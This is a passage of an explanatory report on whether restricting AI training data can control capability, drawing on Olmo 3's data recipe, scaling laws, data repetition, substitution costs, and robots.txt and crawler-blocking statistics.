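# Restricting training data as a way to control AI capability

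## What training data is, and what restricting it would mean

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as web pages, books, computer code, recorded conversations, worked solutions to problems and, increasingly, text written by other AI models. A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude begins as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over trillions of predictions until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. The trained model's capabilities depend on three technical inputs: the data, the algorithms that process it, and computing power, usually shortened to "compute". Each input is a possible control point, a place where someone can limit who gains a capability.

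Governments have so far focused mostly on compute, mainly by limiting exports of advanced chips. Restrictions on data are more varied. Publishers block crawlers and sue AI companies, privacy laws limit the use of personal records, AI companies forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, and some policy proposals would ban the sale of certain data to certain countries. These measures affect the training process at different points.

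### From web crawl to assistant

Most developers disclose little about what their models learned from. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked how much 41 model releases disclosed about pretraining, using 24 criteria. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The 27 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, met about five criteria on average, and none came with an adequate breakdown of its pretraining text by domain. The 14 fully open releases, which also come with data and code, met about 16.

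So the example has to be a fully open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research nonprofit. The model is small by current standards. Its larger version has 32 billion parameters and took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. The leading commercial models use far more parameters and computing power, though their makers mostly don't disclose the amounts.

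The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. The team then removed duplicates, since the same page often appears in many crawls. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents. Removing near-copies and repeated boilerplate as well left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number. Software sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team used the best grades up to seven times and dropped some of the worst.

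The team added academic PDFs from its own crawler, code from GitHub, Wikipedia and pages of mathematics to the web pages. The final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word. Web pages made up 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, code about 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together 0.04%. Pretraining, the stage that uses these trillions of tokens, takes more than 90% of the total compute. The team included a source in pretraining only if it was big enough to matter at that scale, and saved small, valuable sources for later.

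The next stage, midtraining, uses only 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, and a different kind of data. About 58% of the mix is synthetic, meaning written by a model instead of by people: maths problems with solutions, Python programs, questions and answers built from Reddit and Wikipedia pages, and long chains of reasoning, some of them from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the average maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over this stage and the coding score from 19.8 to 31.9. Some of that jump would probably have come with any good data, because developers make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of training, and scores tend to rise when they do. But scores on general question answering rose only from 68.5 to 71.3, so most of the gain in maths seems to come from the choice of data. Restricting the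 data used in the last 2% of a training run could well reduce a model's capability more than removing a tenth of the web.

Post-training turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant through later stages of training that use demonstrations, ratings and practice. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, the team assembled about 2.25 million worked examples. Some of the prompts came from real people (about 76,000 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a chatbot), but QwQ and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The team then added 200,000 preference pairs. Preference data usually records human judgments of which of several model answers is better, but the team took an answer from a large version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 as the better one and an answer from a tiny version as the worse, without having anyone compare them. Training on these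 contrasting pairs improved Olmo 3, although further training on the large model's answers alone had made it worse. In the last stage, the model practiced on about 105,000 problems. Software checked its attempts against reference answers or test cases, and another model scored its open-ended conversation.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | What goes in | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, maths pages, encyclopedias | up to 5.93 trillion tokens |
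| Midtraining | Mostly synthetic maths, code and reasoning, plus the best web pages | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document training | Long PDFs mixed with midtraining data | 50 to 100 billion tokens |
| Worked examples | Prompts with model-written reasoning and answers | about 2.25 million |
| Preference pairs | A better and a worse answer to the same prompt | 200,000 |
| Practice with automatic marking | Problems with tests, reference answers or a model as judge | about 105,000 |

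### Four kinds of data

Public web text makes up most training data by volume, and newer open models use amounts of data of the same order of magnitude as earlier ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio in addition to its predecessor's training data.

Olmo 3's recipe lists no licensed or private data, but commercial developers do buy archives. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, record deals in which Google pays Reddit $60 million a year and OpenAI pays News Corp more than $250 million over five years. They also cite an estimate that today's models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, with the rest in company databases, behind logins and in specialist collections. Much of that is surely worthless for training, but the private stock is still much larger than the public one.

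Human preference and expert data is tiny in volume and expensive per item. Mercor, which pairs AI developers with specialists who write and grade material to order, had annual revenue of about $450 million, according to the same account. The Olmo team could get by with very little of this data because it used the remaining kind, the outputs of other models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Large laboratories use it as well as small ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese open-weight model, describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then merging the experts into a single student model, which produces answers and learns to match the experts' word choices. The experts and the student belong to the same company, so this training doesn't depend on outputs that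 an outsider could withhold.

### A chip and a file

Economists call a good non-rival if many parties can use it at once without using it up, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The 1,024 chips that trained Olmo 3 are rival and excludable, unlike the web text they processed. A chip training one model cannot train another at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the draw of an eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the Olmo cluster needs about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, along with a building and a grid connection that can supply it, and whoever controls the building can shut off the power.

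The cleaned web text comes to 36.5 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. One developer can copy it without depriving another of it. If the Allen Institute took its files offline tomorrow, copies already downloaded would still work. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem" and point out that the usual remedies (intellectual property, contracts, criminal law) work imperfectly, especially across borders.

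Nearly all data is non-rival, though Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that datasets age and that test questions lose their value as a test once they leak into training data. Excludability varies far more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates open government data as non-excludable, a company's proprietary data as excludable, and AI training corpora as a class as "variable". Much of the difference depends on timing. The holder of an unpublished file can exclude everyone, but loses most of that power once a copy gets out. Selling data makes exclusion harder still, because buyers cannot judge a dataset without looking at it, and may no longer need to pay once they have seen all of it.

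### Why compute looks easier to govern, and the reply

Sastry and colleagues based their case for governing AI through compute on a comparison of the inputs to AI. They scored each input on four properties: whether an outsider can detect large-scale use, whether a holder can exclude others, whether anyone can measure the quantity, and whether few suppliers control production. Compute scored high on all four. Data scored low on detection, medium on exclusion and measurement, and low on concentration of supply. Anyone with a website produces data, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, can build.

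The paper acknowledges three limits of using compute to control AI. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some dangerous models may need very little to begin with.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, start from those gaps. They accept all the awkward properties of data and add two more: outsiders can poison it, and traders can move it undetected. They still think data is a useful policy tool that policymakers have neglected. Limits on compute don't target what a model learns, and tests of a finished model come after it has learned it. Removing harmful material from the training set addresses the source of a harmful capability, and it can happen at several points because producers, collectors, vendors and developers all handle the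 data. Their proposals range from hidden markers in sensitive documents to identity checks on buyers.

They also argue that because data needs grow roughly in line with compute, and estimates suggest public text will run out between 2026 and 2032, whoever controls fresh data could restrain the growth of models in general. This is the weaker half of the reply. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer who increases both at the same rate needs only about ten times the data for a hundred times the compute. Hausenloy and colleagues also judged synthetic data "not a viable alternative" for the time being, while warning that it could become one and could escape oversight altogether. Olmo 3's midtraining suggests that it is now viable for mathematics and code. Some kinds of human text are scarce, and the Olmo team, which had 137 billion tokens of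 good code, used them about three times over. But a shortage of human text now restrains a developer much less if it has access to a strong model's outputs.

The two papers disagree partly because they consider data at different scales. Sastry and colleagues scored "data" as a single category, which includes both a web page with a thousand copies and unpublished laboratory results. Their low scores fit the web page well, but a medium score on exclusion is probably too low for laboratory results that haven't leaked.

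### Three aims that pull apart

People who want to restrict training data want different things from it.

One aim is to slow a rival company or country in all areas of AI. Some leakage does no great harm so long as the rival falls behind. The obstacle is that a developer may find other data, or another method, that gives it roughly the same capability. Olmo 3 trained on about one sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size. The latest version of Olmo 3 scores 86.4 on MMLU, a broad academic exam, against 88.8 for Qwen 3, and 78.1 against 70.9 on a 2025 mathematics competition, though it trails by about ten points on graduate-level science questions. This is not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in much besides quantity of data, and Olmo 3 had learned from the answers of Qwen-family models. Still, a developer with a sixth of the text can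 end up close behind, at least when it can train on a good model's answers.

A different aim is to keep one dangerous capability scarce, such as help with designing a pathogen, while leaving general progress alone. Such a capability may require very little data, and limits on compute or model size can miss it entirely. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a harmless benchmark in which a model must outline the object in an image that a phrase describes. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a general one with 3 billion scored 73.4. Military targeting uses the same family of techniques. The example shows that a small model can excel at a narrow task, but not that withholding data would have prevented it. If even one developer trains on the withheld material and releases the parameters, the capability becomes available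 to everyone, so the restriction has to bind friendly developers as tightly as hostile ones.

The third aim is to protect the people whose work or records go into training, through consent, payment or privacy. A restriction can do this without affecting capability. The Olmo team removed 4.9% of its academic PDFs in one step because they exposed personal information such as government identity numbers. This protected the people named in them and left 148 million documents. Conversely, a ban on selling expert-written data to a rival country might slow the rival but would take paid work away from the experts.

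Measures that appear to protect creators can fail to benefit them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. The French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its revenue from such licensing, after pressure from their union. In the other 17 deals, including those of News Corp, Reddit and the academic publisher Wiley, the company that held the rights kept all the money rather than sharing it with the reporters, users and researchers who had written the material.

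## Five questions for judging whether a dataset can be controlled

Whether a restriction can work depends on the particular dataset. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. How much capability does a developer lose without the data?
2. Who already holds copies?
3. What would a substitute cost, in money and time?
4. Does the data keep its value, or does someone have to renew it?
5. Would anyone notice a breach, and could anyone undo it?

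Asking the questions in this order saves work. If developers lose nothing without the data, or everyone already has it, the later answers hardly matter unless the restriction is meant to protect the people the data came from. That kind of restriction can succeed even if no model gets worse.

### Training with and without the data

A researcher can directly measure what a dataset contributes with an ablation, which compares two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did this for websites whose owners tell AI crawlers to stay away. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and dropped every document from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. Over ten general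 benchmarks, the model trained with the blocked pages averaged 42.5 and the model trained without them averaged 42.8. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

Blocked medical text, by contrast, produced a small gain. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on a final 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. It scored 63.0 with them and 61.4 without on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from biomedical research. Adding blocked news or science pages instead changed that score by only 0.2. The medical gain didn't appear on PubMedQA in a much shorter run.

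Both of the models trained from scratch used 100 billion tokens, so other web pages replaced the blocked ones. The result is therefore the loss after the easiest substitution, which is usually what a policymaker wants to know. But overlap between sources can make an ablation misleading. If fifty newspapers cover the same events, removing any one of them will show no effect, even if removing all fifty would. An ablation should therefore remove everything the restriction would reach together. It should also use a model of realistic size, but an ablation of a leading model means paying for a second full training run, so estimates at that scale mostly rely on a formula.

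### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

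Leading models used roughly 15 trillion training tokens in early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). If a restriction removed a quarter of those tokens, the data term in the loss would rise from 410.7/(15 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.084, to about 0.091. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a total loss of about 1.86, that is an increase of less than 0.4%.

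The constants are less reliable than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even worse.

| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 11.25 trillion | Increase |
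| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.006 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.0035 |

All three rows extrapolate to thirty times more data than the largest run they are based on. Still, they all show a small increase, which the developer can in theory cancel by building a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter model would have to grow by about 30% under the published constants and 13% under the refit. Training it would take no more compute than before because it would use fewer tokens, but the larger model would cost more to run afterwards.

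That remedy works less well when data is very scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the formula on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, a tiny amount for their models. They found that the penalty for scarce data grew with model size, whereas the formula implies that it is the same for small and large models.

A bigger problem with using the formula to judge a restriction is that it describes the loss of a random quarter of the data, and restrictions rarely remove text at random. D counts all tokens equally, so a token of spam weighs as much as one from a medical textbook. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants on one fixed mix of sources. Their sampling shows that they considered those sources unequal, since a run of 1.4 trillion tokens went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 13% of the available GitHub code. L is also an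 average over all kinds of text, so a model can lose most of its ability in one field while L barely changes.

The smaller Olmo 3 model's maths score more than doubled during midtraining on 100 billion tokens, mostly of maths, code and reasoning. By the formula, that many tokens should have cut the data term by only about 0.5%. The formula can be very wrong for rare, high-quality text, so only an ablation scored on the relevant skill can reliably measure the effect of such text.

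### Reading the same text again

A developer that loses a quarter of its text can also read the rest more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what a repeat is worth. One with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss ended up only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion tokens once. Gains faded quickly after about 16 epochs. They summarised this as a formula for effective data:

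D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and r a constant of about 15. In the example above, the developer has 11.25 trillion unique tokens and trains on a third of them a second time to get back to 15 trillion. Under the formula, this is equivalent to 14.96 trillion fresh tokens, and the increase in the data term shrinks from 0.007 to less than 0.0001. Losing a random quarter of general web text would therefore have almost no effect on a leading developer's model.

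*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss rises after enough passes over the same data, because the model memorises the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Muennighoff's earlier formula misses this effect, since it implies that extra passes never do harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for it to the scaling law.

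The number of times a model can safely train on the same data also varies. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimated that a token's second use is worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the model saw up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. In their fitted curves, adding compute while the stock of text stayed fixed eventually made the model worse.

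That ceiling seems to depend partly on technique. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training settings to each model's size and number of epochs, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble). Their loss kept falling as they added compute. Both teams used models with at most about 2 billion parameters, so their results don't establish exact limits for a leading laboratory. But a restriction that relies on developers running out of text will probably weaken as training recipes improve.

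### Copies in other hands

To find out who holds copies, an investigator has to establish when the dataset first appeared, which archives collected it, who licensed it, and whether anyone leaked it. For text, it also helps to search for long matching passages. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with New York Times articles. These documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and still made up 0.267% after the blocked sites were removed, largely because other sites had republished the articles. The investigator then needs to count the holders beyond the reach of the restriction, since even one may be enough to defeat it if that holder is willing to share.

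A trained model can also serve as a partial copy of its training data. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had SmolLM2, a small model trained on better collections of maths and code, rewrite ordinary educational web pages. A new model trained only on the rewrites had a prediction error of 0.53 bits per byte on code, compared with 1.04 for one trained on the original pages. On maths, the error fell from 1.33 to 0.80. Roberts and colleagues attribute these gains to what SmolLM2 had learned from the specialised collections, which the new model was not trained on.

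### The cheapest way out

Existing deals give a first estimate of what a substitute would cost. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list book licences from HarperCollins at $5,000 a title, so 10,000 replacement books would cost about $50 million at that price. Free public collections hold prices down, since few buyers will pay much for something close to what they can download.

Developers can also use more compute to make up for limited data. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited compute, ensembles and stronger safeguards against memorising could make 200 million tokens as useful as about a billion would be with the standard training method. Roberts and colleagues had models rewrite their own limited training text, and training on a mixture of originals and rewrites worked better than repeating the originals alone at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. When the rewriter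 is as large as the model in training, rewriting a passage takes about two thirds as much compute as training on it.

A developer facing a restriction can evade it, find a substitute or do without the data. Call the full costs of these routes e, s and w, including delays and any loss of quality, and call the original cost of the data c. A sensible developer takes the cheapest route, so the restriction imposes

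burden = min(e, s, w) − c

The burden can't be negative if the other routes were always available, because a developer would already have taken any cheaper one. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, for a dataset that originally cost $10 million.

| Situation | Evade | Substitute | Do without | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak enforcement | 14 | 40 | 100 | 4 |
| Strong enforcement | 60 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
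| Strong enforcement, and someone publishes a similar dataset | 60 | 12 | 100 | 2 |
| Strong enforcement, and the substitute takes nine months | 60 | 85 | 100 | 50 |

In the last row, the substitute still costs 40, but each month of delay costs another 5. The delay can matter more than the purchase price, especially if the aim is to slow a rival.

Under strong enforcement with no published alternative, raising the cost of evasion from 60 to 600 would not increase the developer's costs, because the developer has already switched to the substitute at 40. Effort spent on any route but the cheapest is wasted. The rule gives an upper limit on the added cost, since developers can mix routes, for instance by smuggling the most valuable tenth of a dataset and replacing the rest. It also leaves out costs to everyone else, such as sellers who lose a customer. The same subtraction works for vendors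 of expert data, using their real prices instead of invented ones.

### Stocks and flows

Some data is a stock, a finished collection that a buyer can take away, such as an archive of satellite images. Other data is a flow that someone keeps producing. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, guywj uses this distinction to ask how countries without leading AI companies could bargain for access to the best models. The seller of a stock has nothing left to withhold once a developer has trained on it, while the seller of a flow still has new data that the developer will come back for.

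guywj's best example is Ukraine, which lets American partners train on millions of drone combat videos without handing over the files. Footage from 2023 is a poor guide to the electronic warfare of 2025, so partners need new material, and a single centre in the defence ministry can change the terms or cut them off. Control at one point is as necessary as renewal. Sensors in factories produce fresh data every second, but thousands of firms own them and no one can speak for all of them.

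Even if new data arrives steadily, cutting it off gives no leverage over a developer whose old data stays useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one dataset loses half its value every six months and another every ten years. A year after a cut-off, a developer with old copies keeps 25% of the first dataset's value and 93% of the second's. British health records arrive continuously and sit largely with one institution, the National Health Service, yet guywj suspects that a single bulk training run could meet a developer's needs for years. An ablation by date could test this by training a model on records up to a certain year, testing it on later ones, and measuring how fast the score drops.

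The argument applies to bargaining, where the holder wants to sell data and still keep some power over the buyer. A government that only wants to deny others a capability can do so by withholding a fixed dataset. This works until someone leaks or rebuilds the dataset, because the government then has no future updates to withhold.

### Noticing a breach and undoing it

The chance of getting caught raises the expected cost of evading a restriction. In the invented example, evasion under weak enforcement had an expected cost of 14 because the developer paid the usual 10 through a middleman and ran a 4% risk of a fine of 100. A 50% risk would raise that cost to 60. The designer of a restriction therefore needs to estimate how often hidden markers in the data, audits or tests for data the model has memorized would detect evasion.

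Such tests can give weak signals. Fan and colleagues prompted models with the openings of New York Times articles and measured the longest stretch that each model reproduced word for word. The model trained on the full collection averaged 23.1, compared with 21.3 for the model trained without the blocked sites. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the score rose from 19.5 for the smallest model they tested to 31.0 for the largest. An outsider with only the score could easily mistake a large model for one trained on the blocked sites.

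If someone proves a breach, deleting the forbidden data doesn't change a model already trained on it. The sure remedy is to retrain from the last version saved before that data was added. If the data was used in post-training, the developer has to repeat only the later, cheaper stages. If it was mixed into pretraining, the developer may have to start over, which would cost millions of dollars even for a model as small as Olmo 3, and far more for a leading commercial one. If the developer has already published the parameters, even retraining won't help.

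## Public web text: crawler blocks and the copies already made

Public web pages supply most of a language model's pretraining text. Developers collect them with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. A site owner can ask a crawler to stay away or try to block it, but neither affects copies already saved.

### Requests and barriers

The usual way to ask is a text file called robots.txt, a convention from the mid-1990s. A well-behaved crawler reads this file before it fetches anything else. Two lines turn away GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI:

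```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash stands for every page on the site. An asterisk in place of the name covers every crawler without its own entry. OpenAI uses separate names for the crawler that builds its search index (OAI-SearchBot) and the program that opens a page when a user asks about it (ChatGPT-User), so a site can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. But the owner has to get the names right. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise as its own but left out ClaudeBot, the one it uses.

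Terms of service can draw finer distinctions than robots.txt, such as allowing academic use only, but most crawlers ignore them. They matter mainly as grounds for a lawsuit, and in some countries a robots.txt opt-out also has legal force. Neither technically prevents a crawler from downloading the page.

The same is true of newer signals that state what a page may be used for. Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, adds the line `Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no` to robots.txt for customers who want it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary for these signals. It had hoped to finish by September 2025, but the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the response to its last call for comments as "not one we anticipated".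 *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August draft, covers only model training and search, and the working group has still not agreed on it. Under the draft, a site that allows search also allows the training of models used only for search. The draft states that preferences are "not a security mechanism".

A barrier, by contrast, stops the server from sending the page. The simplest kind is a server setting that rejects any visitor with a known AI crawler's name. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2024) found this setting about as common on popular sites as robots.txt rules against AI crawlers. A crawler can get past it by giving a false name.

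Cloudflare offers a stronger version, which blocks unverified bots by default. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that all Cloudflare customers could now block crawlers by purpose: search, training, or acting for a user. From 15 September, sites new to Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on pages with ads. Crawlers used for both search and training, such as Google's, would count as training crawlers, so customers who block training would also block Google's crawler unless they opted out.

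Site owners can also charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare launched a "pay-per-crawl" feature in July 2025, which let publishers in a private trial set a price for bots to pay before scraping, ITPro reported. A year later, Cloudflare moved to charging when content appears in AI results, according to *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026). This approach suits search better than training, because nobody can easily count how often a model's answers draw on one page among the billions it was trained on.

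### How much of the web is closed

Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 of the web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text collections built from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team retrieved monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from the Internet Archive, going back to 2016.

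In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler held about 1% of the tokens in the three collections. By April 2024, such sites held 5% to 7%. In C4, the share was about 5% overall and 28% among the largest and most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling on sites with about 45% of C4's tokens, plus or minus about 15 percentage points.

The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer would lose by complying, because a site counted as closed even if it blocked only one organisation. Among C4's largest sources, the sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta.

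The team forecast that the closed share would rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025. The 8% that Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu in January 2025 fits that forecast, although the forecast was for a different collection.

More recent counts cover websites, not tokens, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Zyte (*State of Web Access 2026*) and Thunderbit (in a 2026 blog post) both sell scraping tools. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) studied start-ups that sell to businesses. The researchers run a company that measures how visible a website is in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

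| Count | Sample | Share of sites blocking an AI crawler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zyte | 11,100 popular landing pages | 12.7% by name, and another 27.2% by a rule against all bots |
| Thunderbit | 7,248 of the 10,000 most popular sites | 20.3%, including 17.0% with a rule written for AI |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-up websites | 3.2% (training crawlers) |

Zyte and Thunderbit report fairly similar figures for rules aimed at AI but differ much more on rules against all bots, probably because they define such a block differently. The start-ups block so little because their pages are mostly marketing and documentation, which they want people to find. News sites block far more. Thunderbit found that 47% of them block an AI crawler. In Longpre's sample of the largest sources, news sites with nearly 45% of all news tokens had done so by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier.

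### Whether crawlers comply

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday, citing a later edition, reported that the share was 30% by the fourth quarter. TollBit sells publishers a system for charging AI bots, so it benefits if publishers think robots.txt is failing. Its figures also combine training crawlers with programs that open a page for a user.

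Those programs matter because some companies don't think robots.txt applies to them. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, TollBit found ChatGPT-User on closed pages at nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. OpenAI states in its documentation that the file may not apply when a user has asked for the page. Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey it.

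There is much less evidence on training crawlers alone. Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. They class Bytespider, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, as a training crawler. In TollBit's figures, Bytespider also reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. If a government relied on robots.txt to slow foreign developers, it would mostly slow the ones that chose to obey.

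Even if a site blocks training perfectly, a model that can open an article while answering a question can use the facts in it without having trained on them. To keep the information from the model's users, the site has to block these live visits too.

### What opt-outs cost a model

Fan and colleagues found that removing the blocked sites from a small model's training text did not reduce its overall performance. However, the model became worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting statements altered to mislead it. The researchers suggest that science and medical sites supply much of the structured material, and that news articles help a model reject false claims.

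The second gap may grow because reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025). A developer who obeys every block therefore loses a larger share of reliable news than of unreliable news.

The gap was clearest in biomedicine. Adding the blocked medical sites late in training raised the score on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9, and raised the PubMedQA score by less. Excluding the New York Times had less effect. On 1,000 factual questions about its articles, the model trained with the blocked sites scored 28.9% and the one trained without them scored 27.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

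All of these models were weak, which limits what the experiment can show. Both models trained from scratch scored 32.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. They had little specialist knowledge to lose, so a larger model might show a wider gap.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter rule, using only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They gathered about 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos. They left out text generated by other models because it is unclear whether an open licence can cover the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

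Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests, but the openly licensed text gave the best results on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The openly licensed text did significantly worse on three tests of common sense. They point out that one of these, HellaSwag, depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which their sources barely cover.

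The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's original Llama, on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin on code. It trailed on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests knowledge of how everyday objects work. The second was competitive with Llama 2.

Those rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen 3's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests than both models trained on openly licensed text. The comparison can't separate the effect of licensing from that of a training set 18 to 36 times larger. But the second openly licensed model was trained on some sources up to 16 times, and repeated text is nearly as good as new for only about four passes. A law that limited developers to openly licensed human text would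 therefore start to restrict training at a few trillion tokens, well below what leading developers use, unless it also allowed synthetic text.

### Old copies and fresh text

Common Crawl has saved hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Its crawler checks robots.txt at each visit and obeys it, but a block doesn't affect copies already made. If a newspaper blocks the crawler today, its pages will be left out of future snapshots but remain in the old ones.

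The datasets built from those snapshots are even harder to withdraw. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, RefinedWeb covers 2008 to early 2023, and Dolma covers 2020 to mid-2023. People have downloaded each of the three at least 100,000 times, and later changes to robots.txt don't affect those copies.

A developer can choose to apply current opt-outs to old data, as Fan and colleagues did. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open Swiss models, did the same with FineWeb and its multilingual successor, which removed more text in English than in other languages. Copies republished on other sites still get through this filtering.

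New text is different because nobody has a copy yet. A snapshot from 2024 contains nothing about a software library released in 2026. Developers who want that material must crawl for it, buy it or find it republished, and a barrier put up before publication can make all three harder or more expensive. This gives publishers some leverage over what models know about recent events, but probably not much over general ability. Even on questions drawn from Reuters articles, adding the blocked news sites late in training changed the score from 65.1 to 64.6, which is within the noise.

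### How much text there is

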